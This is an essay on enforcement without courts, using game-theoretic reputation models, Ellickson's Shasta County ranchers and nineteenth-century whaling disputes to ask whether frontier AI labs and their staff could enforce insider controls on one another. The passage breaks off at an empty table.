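# Enforcement without courts: when it works, and whether frontier AI labs meet the conditions

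## What enforcement without courts requires

Extralegal enforcement means making people keep rules or promises without state courts or police, through means such as gossip, refusal to deal or expulsion from a group. Cattle ranchers, whaling captains, diamond dealers, medieval merchants and cotton traders have all relied on it, some of them for generations. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, need rules to stop their own people from misusing those models. If no state agency enforces those rules, can rival labs and their staff enforce them on each other?

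The rules in question are insider controls, meaning rules or safeguards that limit what a lab's staff and executives can do with its models, computing power and model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough hardware could run). A lab might require two people to approve any copy of the weights. It might log every use of an unreleased model, including the chief executive's, and have someone outside the user's team read the logs. It might also forbid staff to run a model with its safety training removed unless a named group has approved the purpose. These controls slow down the people who work under them, and outsiders can rarely see whether anyone follows them.

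Whalers settled by custom who owned a contested whale. Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, uses them as a counterexample to the "legal-centralist" view that the state alone creates property rights. Ellickson counts Thomas Hobbes among those who at times fell into this view. The whalers' case is enough to refute it as a general claim, but does not show which groups can manage without the state.

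### Private ordering, norms and the shadow of the law

Private ordering covers rules that people make and apply to themselves, through custom, contract or an association. It only partly overlaps with extralegal enforcement, because courts can enforce some private rules. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) used the term for divorcing couples who write their own settlement, which a court will then enforce. Estimates at the time suggested that fewer than one in ten divorces involved a dispute contested in court. The law still affected the rest, because a spouse who expects a judge to award half the house has little reason to accept a quarter of it.

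The shadow of the law is the effect that available courts and regulators have on private bargains and penalties, even when nobody uses them. It complicates any account of a trade that governs itself, since merchants who never sue each other may be honest partly because they could.

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow, expect each other to follow, and enforce with informal penalties. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, point out that some scholars use the word for anything people regularly do, while others also require a belief that people ought to do it. They use "norm" for behaviour supported by such beliefs and "convention" for regular behaviour without them. Driving on the right starts as a convention and becomes a norm once people think that driving on the left is wrong as well as foolish. The penalties they list range from gossip and insults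 to shunning, boycotts, destruction of property and violence.

Ellickson hypothesizes that useful norms tend to develop in close-knit groups, whose members have continuing relationships that give each of them the information and power to discipline the others. He had already studied such a group, cattle ranchers in rural California. Enforcement depends on whether members hear about misconduct and have something to withhold from the person responsible. Living near one another is neither necessary nor sufficient.

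### Two traders and the temptation to cheat

Suppose Anna and Ben trade cloth for silver by courier, each sending a parcel before seeing the other's. Each can send what they promised or send rubbish. The numbers below give each trader's gain or loss from one exchange.

| | Ben is honest | Ben cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna is honest** | Anna 1, Ben 1 | Anna −2, Ben 3 |
| **Anna cheats** | Anna 3, Ben −2 | Anna 0, Ben 0 |

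Suppose Anna and Ben trade, and each can be honest or cheat. If Ben is honest, Anna gets 3 if she cheats and 1 if she is honest. If Ben cheats, she gets 0 if she cheats and loses 2 if she is honest. Cheating is better for her either way, and the same is true for Ben. So both cheat and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had been honest. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) uses it to model merchants at the Champagne fairs, the great French markets of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Sellers there sometimes showed samples and promised to deliver the rest later.

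If Anna and Ben trade repeatedly, cheating today gains Anna an extra 2 but loses her 1 in every later round, because Ben will stop trading with her. How much those later losses matter to her depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next round. It is below 1 because people are impatient and because the next round may never come. Dixit (2001), in *On Modes of Economic Governance*, multiplies these two effects together. A trader who values a benefit next year at 0.95 of the same benefit today, and has a 95% chance of still being in business, has an effective δ of about 0.9.

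A threat to withhold future dealings has no force on someone who expects no future dealings. This is called the last-round problem. If Anna and Ben both know that they will stop after ten exchanges, neither has anything to lose in the tenth, so both cheat in it. Honesty in the ninth then protects nothing, so both cheat in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier exchange, back to the first. A milder version arises when just one person privately plans to leave, such as a merchant about to retire or emigrate. Dixit's model includes a fraction of traders who live for a single period, and they always cheat.

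So far only Ben punishes Anna. Economists call this bilateral punishment, in which only the victim stops dealing with the cheater. Under multilateral punishment, the whole group stops, including members who lost nothing. Online marketplaces work this way. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) explains that an eBay seller who cheats one buyer and gets a bad rating may lose many other buyers, most of whom live far away and would have dealt with that seller only once.

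Multilateral punishment lets people trust partners they will never meet again. Milgrom and colleagues prove this for a rule under which a merchant who cheats must behave honestly in the next round while the next partner cheats in return, after which the offender is back in good standing. With the numbers in the table, a merchant who cheats gains 2 today but is 3 worse off tomorrow, losing 2 instead of earning 1, so the threat deters cheating whenever δ is at least two thirds. This holds however merchants are matched, as long as each knows how the next partner behaved.

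### When honesty pays

A single inequality brings these pieces together. Let G be the one-time gain from cheating, over and above what honesty would have brought in that round. Let v be the benefit of each honest round, p the chance that others catch the cheat, and s the share of future dealings that a caught cheat loses. Honesty pays if

G ≤ p · s · δv / (1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the expected loss from cheating. An honest round next time is worth δv today, the one after that is worth δ²v, and so on, so all future honest dealing is worth δv/(1 − δ) today. A caught cheat loses only a share s of that value, and others catch the cheat only with probability p, so the expected loss is p × s × δv/(1 − δ). A self-interested person stays honest if the gain from cheating is no larger than this.

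If v = 1 and δ = 0.9, the future is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which adds up to 9. A group that catches every cheat and shuts each one out completely deters cheating for gains up to 9. If it catches only half of them (p = 0.5) and those caught lose half their future dealings (s = 0.5), it deters cheating only for gains up to 2.25, a quarter as much, because p and s multiply.

By the same arithmetic, bilateral punishment is weak in a large trade. If Anna has twenty equally good partners and only the one she cheats stops trading with her, s is 0.05. Even with certain detection, the threat then deters cheating only for gains up to 0.45. Her temptation in the table is 2, so she cheats.

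The inequality is a simplification that draws on several models. Milgrom and colleagues derive a condition of the same form, with p and s both equal to 1. In one of their numerical examples, a cheat makes seven times the honest profit of a round, checking a partner's record costs a third of the honest profit, and δ is 0.9. Future rounds are then worth six times the honest profit of a round (two thirds of 9), which equals the extra gain from cheating. There is a precedent for p in Dixit's model, where a cheat gets a public "Bad" label only with some probability and keeps it for life. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed in general terms how sanctions by third parties can keep people honest when they change partners over time. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, applied a reputation model to eleventh-century merchants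 and the agents they employed overseas.

### Four conditions

Each term in the inequality corresponds to a condition a group must meet. A close-knit community raises s and, to some extent, p. Repeated dealing raises δ and v. Observable defection, meaning that others can see when someone breaks a rule for private gain, raises p. Bounded stakes keep G small compared with what the rule-breaker would lose in future dealings.

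A high s depends on people joining the boycott even though they lost nothing to the cheater and may be giving up a profitable partner. Milgrom and colleagues argue that merchants join because anyone who fails to punish a cheater is punished in turn, and the others carry out that punishment for the same reason. In their simple game the punisher also profits directly by cheating the cheater, but few real boycotts are that profitable.

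Evidence from western Kenya, which Wolitzky summarises, suggests how much enforcement without courts depends on social ties. Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty read the minutes of school committees and found that parents who had not paid faced fewer sanctions and less verbal pressure in ethnically mixed areas, where schools also had less money. They attribute this to information and mutual favours passing within ethnic groups but not between them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* likewise describes the threat of exclusion as powerful in small groups whose members can observe each other accurately.

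Exclusion also has to be hard to evade. An eBay seller with a ruined rating can often open a new account, so the worst the group can do is treat a cheat as a newcomer. Wolitzky describes one remedy, which is to make newcomers trade on poor terms until they have proved themselves. That makes starting again less attractive, but it also treats honest newcomers badly.

Repeated dealing has a large effect on deterrence because δ appears twice in the formula. With full detection and exclusion and v = 1, a δ of 0.95 deters gains up to 19, while 0.9 deters gains up to 9 and 0.8 only up to 4. A trade whose members begin to doubt its future can therefore lose most of its deterrence before anyone leaves. North, in an essay of his own, adds that cooperation is also hard to sustain when there are many players or they know little about each other.

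Information about past conduct is rarely free. Milgrom and colleagues prove that if partners never meet twice and nobody can learn about a stranger's past, every trader cheats at every opportunity. Their remedy is a judge with no power to seize anything. Before a deal, a trader pays the judge to say whether the other party has any unpaid judgments. If the other party then cheats, a trader who made this check can appeal at a further cost. The judge awards damages and records any refusal to pay. Since nobody will trade honestly with a person who has an unpaid judgment, paying is usually cheaper than refusing. The award has to be large enough to deter cheating and make an appeal worthwhile for the victim, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than lose future trade.

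It is doubtful that the fairs ever worked like this. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015) objects that the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges, and Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* notes research questioning whether the merchants' legal code existed. The proofs do not depend on the history, but the fairs are poor evidence that anyone has run such a system without a state.

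Other arrangements for spreading information are better documented. Dixit retells a story from Diego Gambetta's study of the Sicilian mafia, in which a cattle breeder and a butcher each expect the other to cheat. Both pay a third man, Peppe, who takes 2 percent for information and more if he also guarantees the deal. On eBay, victims had reason to keep quiet. Buyers and sellers rated each other, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return, and a study of transactions from 2006 and 2007 found strong signs that sellers retaliated this way. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only buyers gave ratings.

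Kandori found an example in which a community sustains cooperation without this machinery, even though each member knows only their own experience. It works by contagion. A person who meets a cheat starts cheating others, and distrust spreads until it reaches the original offender. Milgrom and colleagues report Kandori's own judgement that such a system is "brittle", since a minor disturbance can end honest trade altogether. Wolitzky argues that once a model allows for a few players who do not behave as expected, community enforcement needs penalties aimed at particular people, which require a good deal of communication.

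Bounded stakes may be the most demanding condition. In the inequality, enough patience can offset any gain, however large, but in practice it can fall short. Richman (2002), in *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts*, argues that a diamond dealer can gain more by stealing a parcel of stones than he could expect to earn honestly afterwards. In his account, lost business alone therefore cannot deter the theft, so the trade also has to draw on family and religious ties.

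Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, derive a stricter limit. In their model, honest deals sometimes fail by chance, and later partners see only that a deal failed. Anyone who punishes failure will therefore sometimes punish the innocent, who then stop cooperating too. Under these assumptions, no cooperation survives once the extra gain from cheating exceeds the benefit of one honest round, no matter how patient people are. If one honest deal in nine fails by chance, the limit falls to about half a round's benefit, compared with nine rounds' benefit in the worked example above, which has no such noise. The result holds only for equilibria in which partners never settle on an outcome that is worse for both than another they could sustain. Still, it suggests that the inequality overstates how much cooperation community enforcement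 can support where accidents are common and stakes are high. Fixed partnerships sustain cooperation better in these conditions because distrust stays between the two people involved.

The inequality is also optimistic in assuming that a caught cheat will deal honestly with whatever partners remain. Someone who has already lost half their partners has less to lose from a second breach and may risk one. But the inequality also leaves out guilt, which can deter cheating. McAdams and Rasmusen note that guilt works even when nobody else finds out, which makes it most useful where p is low. They also expect a given level of guilt to become less effective as the material reward for a breach grows.

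### Labs policing labs, staff policing staff

Two communities might enforce insider controls, and each needs its own test. One is the labs themselves, a small number of rival companies. They could punish a lab that loosens its controls by refusing to share security information, work on common standards or sign agreements with it. The other is the researchers, engineers and executives who work in the labs. They could refuse to hire, recommend or collaborate with a person who has broken the rules. For a lab, v is what it gains each year from being on good terms with its competitors, and for an employee, it is roughly the value of a year of a good career.

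Enforcement also depends on who breaks the rule. An engineer who secretly copies model weights wrongs the employer, which then has good reason to dismiss the engineer, though it is unclear whether the next employer will care. A chief executive who orders the logging switched off acts with the company's authority. Colleagues who object must try to discipline their boss, and rival labs may never hear of the order. A lab's staff could therefore be quite good at restraining each other and still be unable to restrain its leaders.

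Both communities also differ from the traders in the models in whom they can hurt. Anna's victim is another trader, who knows of the loss and can stop dealing with her. Ellickson's hypothesis also concerns norms that reduce costs for a group's members, and does not predict that outsiders will benefit. Misuse of a powerful AI model could do most of its damage to people who neither work for a lab nor deal with one, so they have no dealings to withdraw.

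## Ranchers and stray cattle in Shasta County

When a cow breaks into a neighbour's field, the neighbour can see the damage, can often tell from the brand whose cow it is, and will probably have to deal with its owner for years. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) studied how people settled such incidents in Shasta County, in northern California. He later expanded the article into the book *Order Without Law* (1991).

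The study began as a test of an argument by the economist Ronald Coase, who imagined a rancher whose cattle stray into a farmer's crops. Suppose a fence would cost $100 and prevent $300 of damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he builds the fence to save $300. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer can offer him $200 to build it, which leaves both better off. If bargaining costs nothing, the rancher builds the fence either way, and the law affects only who pays for it.

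Shasta County suited the test because its law varied from place to place. In "open range", which covered most of the county, a cattle owner generally owed nothing for accidental damage to unfenced land. In "closed range", the owner owed compensation even if he had taken every care. The elected Board of Supervisors could close the range area by area, and had closed 28 areas by 1981. In 1973 it closed 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain, and in 1982 it refused to close a larger adjacent area. Ellickson could therefore compare neighbours living under the two rules.

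Ellickson interviewed 73 people, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were landowners: eleven cattle ranchers, four farmers and thirteen owners of "ranchettes", small rural plots that rarely earned their owners much. Fifty were specialists such as judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials, including five who were also counted as landowners. The sample was small and not random. He sought out people who had suffered from stray cattle or fought over closures, and he thought older, long-settled and cooperative residents were over-represented. To check their accounts, he searched court files and compared aerial photographs from before and after the 1973 closure.

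Closing the range made no difference to the fences between ranches and farms, as Coase's argument predicts. But it did not change who bore the losses either. Nearly everyone held that an owner answers for his animals, in open range as much as in closed. When Kevin O'Hara's cattle destroyed a neighbour's corn, he insisted on paying, and said that the legal status of the land would not have affected how he felt. (Ellickson changed the names of private individuals.)

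Ellickson concluded that Coase predicted the right outcome for the wrong reason. The law made no difference because learning and enforcing it was more trouble than a little lost grass was worth. Caplan (1992) adds that if people find the law too much trouble to learn, they will ignore it even if lawmakers improve it.

Residents' knowledge of the law fits this account. Of 25 landowners, 21 knew whether they lived in open or closed range, though a fierce political fight over the subject had ended only months before. Most believed that cattle owners were always liable in closed range and never in open range. In fact, an owner in open range was liable if his cattle broke through a "lawful fence" or if he deliberately drove them onto another person's land. A lawful fence had three tight strands of barbed wire on posts no more than 16½ feet apart, or was something as strong. The lawyers, judges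 and adjusters knew less than the landowners about where the closed areas were, and one adjuster thought the whole county was closed range. They also wrongly assumed that victims in closed range had to prove carelessness.

Most ranchers could follow the norm with little extra effort, because the fences they wanted for their own herds also largely kept cattle off neighbours' land. In 1982 fenced pasture rented for about $10 a month for a cow and calf, and unfenced pasture for about $3, although both supplied the same amount of grass. Ranchers paid the difference because fences protect a herd from thieves, predators, poisonous plants and badly bred bulls. The exceptions were the "traditionalists", who let their herds roam unfenced mountain forest each summer. Fencing those huge tracts would have cost more than it was worth, and the roaming cattle provoked most of the campaigns to close the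 range.

### How neighbours enforced the norm

A victim first telephoned the owner. The call did the owner a favour, because a stray cow is valuable, and an owner who was a good neighbour apologised, thanked the caller and fetched the animal. Victims put up with minor losses. Ranchers sometimes fed a neighbour's cow for months until the next round-up, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and almost never asked for the money. Wild deer ate the same grass every winter, so losing a little to cattle seemed a normal part of country life.

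Neighbours did, however, keep a rough mental account of who owed whom, and it covered water, fence repairs, controlled burns and the volunteer fire department as well as cattle. A debt over cattle could cancel a debt over water. Such an account takes no effort to keep and saves people from settling every incident separately. Some preferred to be owed. Larry Brennan, a ranchette owner, lost hay worth $300 to $500 to the cattle of Frank Ellis, a large-scale rancher, and turned down Ellis's offer to replace it. He partly blamed himself for stacking the hay in the open, but he also wanted Ellis in his debt because that gave him some influence over what Ellis did next.

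Neighbors dealt with each other on many matters, which helps explain why a victim could often discipline an offender without help from others. Unlike a merchant with many trading partners, a rancher cannot easily replace a neighbor.

If the owner let his debts grow, the victim told other people. Gossip takes little effort to spread, and it frightened families who had lived in the county for generations and meant to stay. One resident said he had deliberately spread word of a traditionalist's rudeness when collecting strays, and had received an apology. The evidence is thin. Yngvesson, in *Beastly Neighbors* (1993), objects that it consists largely of residents' own remarks about their gossiping, which do not show that gossip worked as they believed.

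When words failed, victims acted against the animals. Two people admitted driving strays to a place where the owner would find it very inconvenient to retrieve them. Six landowners said they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal if it came back, and Ellickson learned the names of two people who had shot cattle. One rancher said he had castrated a bull that kept trespassing, after a law enforcement official promised to have "deaf ears". Killing a neighbour's stray was a crime in California, but residents thought it fair after repeated trespasses, especially if the owner had been warned. The penalty was also limited, since a yearling sold for about $375 at the local auction in 1982 and an owner who took the warning seriously lost nothing.

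It mattered that these steps were easy for the victim to take. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* (1999) points out that no tax funds the enforcement of a norm, so those who punish have to bear the burden themselves. Proportion also mattered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people find delayed or disproportionate punishment hard to understand, which often makes it ineffective. Shasta residents aimed to "get even", and everyone else would presumably have seen a victim who shot a cow for a first, minor trespass as the offender.

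Ellickson ranks a complaint to county officials as more serious than any of this. Established ranchers avoided complaining to officials unless thieves had taken their animals. Ranchette owners were more willing to call the Animal Control Officer, who would find the cattle's owner and ask him to collect them. Officials sometimes hinted that they might seize the herd, but this was mostly bluff. The officer's department impounded only one animal from 1980 to 1982.

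Claims for money were even rarer. In most years nobody in the county sued over trespassing livestock. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall one claim by a rancher for trespass damage in twenty years. Residents thought cash was too impersonal a remedy between neighbours. If your goat ate someone's tomatoes, you helped to replant them. Residents thought hiring a lawyer was worse, because it escalated the quarrel and cost both sides money.

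### The rancher who did not care

Gossip did not get Frank Ellis to control his cattle. He had arrived in about 1973, and by 1981 his men were letting two to three thousand cattle roam an area where almost every other rancher used fences. At least eight ranchette owners built fences to keep his animals out. Because he did not care what they thought of him, some of them reported him to the county Cattlemen's Association, hoping he would value his standing among other big ranchers, but he did not. Other residents stole his cattle, and one joked that everyone in Oak Run ate Ellis beef. The association's president later said that informal pressure would not work on Ellis because he had not been in the county long enough.

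Ellis's neighbour Doug Heinz seized three of his cows, kept them for three months without telling him, and then sued him for $750 in damage and feed. Ellis sued back for $11,500, accusing Heinz of shooting two others. They settled for $400, which Ellis's insurer paid. Heinz also gathered 42 signatures on a petition to close the range.

Ellis finally gave in when John Caton, the local member of the Board of Supervisors, threatened to support a closure unless Ellis fenced three miles of road. Ellis built the fence, which cost perhaps $10,000. By then beef prices had fallen and the banks were taking his herd. When he left the county in May 1982, he ordered his men to tear the fence down.

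The penalties that worked on others were less effective against Ellis because he had few ties that his neighbours could cut and, towards the end, no future in the county to protect. Ellickson notes that people without a long future together are more likely to turn to lawyers and politicians.

### The hypothesis and its limits

Ellickson used this study to develop his hypothesis that the norms of close-knit groups tend to maximise members' total welfare in their everyday dealings with one another. In Shasta County, neighbours avoided the cost of claims by accepting small losses and informally settling what they owed each other. Most people expected that, over the years, they would sometimes owe their neighbours and sometimes be owed.

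The hypothesis covers only a group's own members and only ordinary problems. Ellickson assumes some background rules, legal or otherwise, that secure people's basic rights, so he does not claim that neighbours could have dealt with murder in the same way. Because the hypothesis concerns total welfare, it does not imply that each member gets a fair share. *Among the Tribes of Shasta County* (1993) notes that Ellickson also sets aside norms of pure charity.

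Even within these limits, the hypothesis is hard to test. Herbert Jacob, reviewing *Order Without Law*, complains that Ellickson never demonstrates his claim that norms minimize losses and never says how to tell a close-knit group from a looser one. Without such a test, a defender could explain away any failure by saying that the group was not close-knit enough. Jacob also doubts that the hypothesis fits whalers, to whom Ellickson applied it.

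Caplan finds no theory in Ellickson's book of why good norms should win out. In Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*, David Friedman suggests that they spread because small groups with useful norms prosper, recruit and attract imitators. On that account, a norm that helps only if everyone follows it will not arise, because no small group gains by adopting it first. Eric Posner goes further in *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms* (1996), arguing that close-knit groups will have inefficient norms under many plausible conditions. The Shasta study cannot settle the question, because Ellickson found a norm that people followed and enforced but did not measure whether another would have left them better off.

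### Highway collisions

The informal system worked much less well on the roads. When a car or truck hit a cow, people were more likely to make formal claims. Jacob reports that Ellickson attributed this to the insurance companies, strangers and sometimes large sums involved. People still settled most minor collisions without going to court.

Highway accidents involving cattle can lead to very large payments. The La Grande Observer's *Cows on the freeway?* reports that a bull's owners had an insurer that agreed to pay $500,000 after a trucker died in a 2018 accident involving the bull on an Oregon highway. Even after inflation, that is hundreds of times the price of a Shasta yearling. Neighbours could not settle such a debt with favours, and the victim's family may have no other dealings with the rancher. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Shively v. Dye Creek Cattle Company* records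 a California case in which motorists sued over a collision in an open-range county and the cattle company argued that it owed them no duty.

Large stakes are only part of the explanation. Yngvesson points to Bob Moquet, a traditionalist who, with his brother, filed many small claims against motorists who had killed their cattle. A dead cow was worth about as much as the hay that Brennan had let Ellis's cattle eat, but a passing trucker, unlike Ellis, would never be around to return a favour. The comparison is imperfect because Ellickson regarded Moquet as a deviant even by local standards and thought the suits were partly meant to test a new judge's sympathy for open-range ranching.

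### Inequality and the reach of the law

Yngvesson mainly argues that Ellickson mistook a hierarchy for a close-knit group. Ranching families had money in land, long-standing ties to officials and the support of other ranchers, including those who fenced in their own herds. Ranchette owners were mostly newcomers with few allies. Ellickson treats Ellis and Heinz as "odd ducks", but Yngvesson sees their feud as part of a struggle over whether traditional ranchers would keep running the county.

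The fight over Heinz's petition only partly fits that picture. A small sheep rancher organised a counter-petition, drafted by Larry Brennan, the ranchette owner whose hay Ellis's cattle had eaten. It drew 146 signatures, mostly from local residents. Still, Ellickson's own evidence supports part of her criticism. He found traditionalists less scrupulous than other ranchers, which he suggested was because they had fewer and shorter ties to the people their cattle bothered. His theory would predict this difference, but the difference also means that the close-knit group was smaller than the county.

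Yngvesson also doubts that neighbourliness explains the lack of lawsuits. Courts tend to dismiss quarrels between neighbours as trivial, and suing over a few hundred dollars is expensive, so some victims may have put up with their losses for lack of a better option. This is plausible for the poorer ranchette owners, but it does not explain why ranchers also refrained from making insurance claims, which need no court, or why people in closed range, where the law favoured victims, spoke of restraint in much the same way as those in open range.

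Her argument about the influence of law is harder to answer. Officials reminded victims that cattlemen had rights in open range, and warned offenders that the Board might close it. Ranchers feared closure mainly because they thought it would make them liable to motorists, a danger Ellickson says they exaggerated. The fear still made traditionalists reluctant to let cattle roam in closed areas, and fewer loose cattle meant fewer ruined crops. The law of road accidents therefore affected how many disputes neighbours had, even if trespass law had no visible effect on how they settled them.

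Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, objects more broadly that law also defines who owns land, what a grazing lease allows and where the county ends, and that it helped create the division between old and new owners. Ellickson's comparison cannot test these effects, because property law was the same on both sides of the line. His evidence shows that neighbours could do without trespass law while courts and police protected their title to the land.

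## Whaling captains: rivals whose rules held until the industry declined

Unlike a rancher's cattle, a whale belonged to nobody until a crew caught it, and no police patrolled the open ocean. Captains competed for the same whales, whereas neighbours and trading partners can usually both gain from getting along. Yet Ellickson finds no reported American lawsuit over who owned a whale at sea until the 1850s, after more than a century of American whaling.

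Captains had good reason to cheat. Courts in the mid- to late nineteenth century valued single whales at $2,000 to $3,000, when an average American family earned about $600 to $800 a year. Ownership was also easy to dispute. Crews hunted from small boats, usually by striking a whale with a harpoon tied to a line and killing it once it tired. A whale might break the line and escape with the harpoon in its side, and another ship's crew might then kill it. A dead whale might also drift away in a storm, and another ship might find it.

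Ellickson finds that whalers did not award a whale to whoever ended up holding it or to the crew that killed it. The first rule would have been the simplest, but he points out that ships would then have waited for others to do the dangerous work and pulled the carcass away with a stronger line. Under the second, crews would have had little reason to wound a whale first or to retrieve a lost carcass.

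### Three rules for a contested whale

British whalers off Greenland followed the "fast-fish" rule, in which "fast" means attached. A ship owned a whale, alive or dead, as long as a line or anything else joined it to the ship or one of its boats. If the whale came loose, anyone could take it. The whales there were right whales, which are slow and fairly docile, so the crew that landed the first harpoon usually kept hold. When a right whale died, it often sank, and the crew had to cut the line. The carcass floated up a few days later, when the crew might be far away, and the rule let any ship that found it use it.

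The rule could be harsh. The historian Robert Deal's *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish* draws on the writings of William Scoresby, an English captain who accepted that a ship towing a dead whale through a storm lost it if the line broke. Otherwise, he argued, captains would leave loose whales alone for fear of a lawsuit. But in 1812 his boats were helping the John, captained by his father, when the John's harpoon came out of a whale and Scoresby's crew took the animal. He agreed that custom gave it to his crew, but thought that "the laws of honour" gave it to the John.

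Sperm whales swim faster, dive deeper and fight harder than right whales, so a crew was more likely to lose its line or have to cut it. Instead of tying the line to the boat, some New Englanders tied it to a drogue, a float about two feet square that tired the whale and showed where it was. The fast-fish rule would have given these crews no claim to the whale, and American whalers tended to use a rule called "iron holds the whale". The first crew to fix a harpoon in a whale had the sole right to it as long as they kept up the chase. In some places they also had to claim it before another crew began stripping off the blubber. Sperm whales swim in schools, and the rule let a crew strike several quickly without stopping to secure each one. Captains could disagree about whether a chase was still on, but Ellickson argues that the larger catch was worth the extra disputes.

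In a few places, custom divided the rewards of a catch between two parties. Around the Galápagos Islands, a ship that slowed a sperm whale by attaching a drogue shared it equally with the ship that took it. The first ship to find a large school could therefore attach drogues to as many whales as possible and leave later arrivals to kill them. On Cape Cod, crews shot finback whales from a distance with bomb-lances. The whales sank and washed ashore days later. By custom, the shooter owned the carcass, and whoever found it on the beach received a small reward.

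Ellickson argues that each rule suited its fishery by limiting both wasted whales and the cost of disputes. He admits that he worked out these explanations after the fact, and that whalers varied their rules by place, even where several species swam together. *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (2012) reports a laboratory experiment that gives his theory only limited support, because giving people two types of prey was not enough by itself to produce two different rules.

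### How scattered ships stayed close-knit

Whaling ships hunted in every ocean, but they came from few places. In 1774 over half of New England's whaling fleet sailed from Nantucket, an island off Massachusetts where most families were related by marriage. By 1857 half of all American whaling ships belonged to nearby New Bedford. Captains also moved between national fleets, and 149 Nantucketers had commanded British whaling ships by 1812. So a captain who cheated a stranger in the Pacific could expect people at home to hear about it.

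Voyages could last three years or more, and crews met when they stopped at the same ports, such as Lahaina in Hawaii. At sea they held "gams", visits of several hours at which officers swapped news of whales, passed on letters and traded supplies. One New England captain got an anchor from an English ship for 40 pounds of tobacco and a steering oar.

These contacts gave rivals something to withhold from each other. Deal explains that a captain who took advantage of another ship off Greenland might later need its help to escape the ice. Crews also helped catch whales that other ships had harpooned, without asking for a share, and expected those ships to do the same for someone else. Although a captain could gain from a disputed whale only at a rival's expense, both benefited from staying on good terms.

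### Captain Parker and the anchored whale

A dispute from 1852 shows how captains judged each other. *Laws of Honour* (Deal, 2010) reconstructs it from court files and a captain's journal. It took place in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, where whalers hunted bowheads, a type of right whale. In thick fog, a crew from the Hillman killed a bowhead, anchored it and marked it with a flag. The next day the mate in charge told Avery Parker, captain of the Zone, that the only whale they had seen was heading out to sea. Captain Bennett of the Massachusetts, which had agreed to share its catch with the Hillman, also told Parker that they had killed nothing. Minutes later Parker came across the anchored whale, and he kept it even after his men found the Hillman's harpoons in it.

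Bennett and the Hillman's captain came aboard and accused Parker of theft. Parker asked why they had lied to him. Whalers expected each other to give honest news about whales, so both sides had broken a rule.

All the captains in the area heard about the quarrel, and forty or fifty of them discussed it further when they gathered in Hawaii that autumn. They do not seem to have shunned Parker. Three captains had tea with him a week after the incident, and two ships came to help when the Zone lost its anchor. Captain John Holt told both Parker and Bennett that he thought Parker was in the right. In the inequality, *p* was close to 1 because everyone knew what Parker had done, and *s* was close to 0 because few thought he deserved to lose anything for it.

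In 1854 the ships' owners asked two captains to arbitrate. Parker's side chose Holt. The two arbitrators disagreed, so they brought in a third captain. Holt had suggested him, and he had been one of Parker's guests at tea. The three awarded the whale to the Zone because Bennett had misled Parker. The Hillman's owners accepted the decision at first, but sued after finding evidence that Parker had lied and had tried to rig the hearing. The federal court in Boston gave them the whale. Gossip and arbitration had delayed a lawsuit by two years, but neutral judges were hard to find in a small community.

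Deal thinks Ellickson makes whalers' rules sound much more settled than they were. Ellickson relied heavily on court reports, especially where both sides agreed on the custom. In *Swift v. Gifford*, lawyers for both ships signed a statement that a harpooner could claim an escaped whale until the ship that killed it had finished cutting it up. Deal finds that whalers applied this time limit only to drifting carcasses. In another case, he finds no agreed rule at all in the testimony of crewmen and expert witnesses (*The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, 2011). He believes captains mostly compromised, guided by a loose sense of honour.

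This weakens Ellickson's claim that each rule was fitted to its fishery more than it weakens his claim that whalers could manage without courts. Deal agrees that whalers were close-knit and usually settled their own disputes, and he finds no evidence of violence at sea over a contested whale. He attributes the lack of violence partly to the chain of command, since the mates in charge of the boats were unlikely to start a fight without their captain's orders.

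### The lawsuits from the Sea of Okhotsk

All five reported American cases over the ownership of whales at sea arose in the Sea of Okhotsk. A court in Hawaii, then an independent kingdom, decided one of them. Ellickson dated four of the catches to between 1852 and 1862 and could not date the fifth. Deal, working from the case files, dates the disputes to 1852, 1856, 1858, 1863 and 1867.

Ellickson says the reason for these lawsuits is unclear and offers two possible explanations in a footnote. One is that whalers had begun to foresee the end of their dealings with one another, which would be an example of the last-round problem. American whaling started to decline in the 1850s and lost many ships in the Civil War of 1861 to 1865. A captain who expected to leave the trade soon had less reason to protect his good name in it. Ellickson notes that in two of the cases both ships came from New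 Bedford, so even whalers at the core of the community were going to court.

His other explanation is that bowheads are fairly passive, so the fast-fish rule may have suited them better than "iron holds the whale". Americans who were used to hunting sperm whales may have had trouble switching back.

Deal rejects both explanations. Americans were already using "iron holds the whale" for right whales in 1769, so they had no need to switch. Whaling was still generally profitable before the Civil War. Many captains from the same community also hunted bowheads in the Western Arctic and wintered in Hawaii alongside the Okhotsk captains. If whalers were cheating because their industry was dying, there should have been lawsuits from the Western Arctic too, but there were none.

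He points instead to local conditions. Ice often kept ships away from the shallow bays where their boats hunted, so crews anchored dead whales and left them, which tempted other crews to take them. Catches in the Sea of Okhotsk also became erratic from 1858, while those in the Western Arctic were fairly steady. As a rough check, the table uses Deal's figures to show the season's catch for the ship that had to leave without the whale in each dispute, alongside the average for the Okhotsk fleet.

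| Year | Ship that left without the whale | Its catch (barrels of oil) | Fleet average (barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
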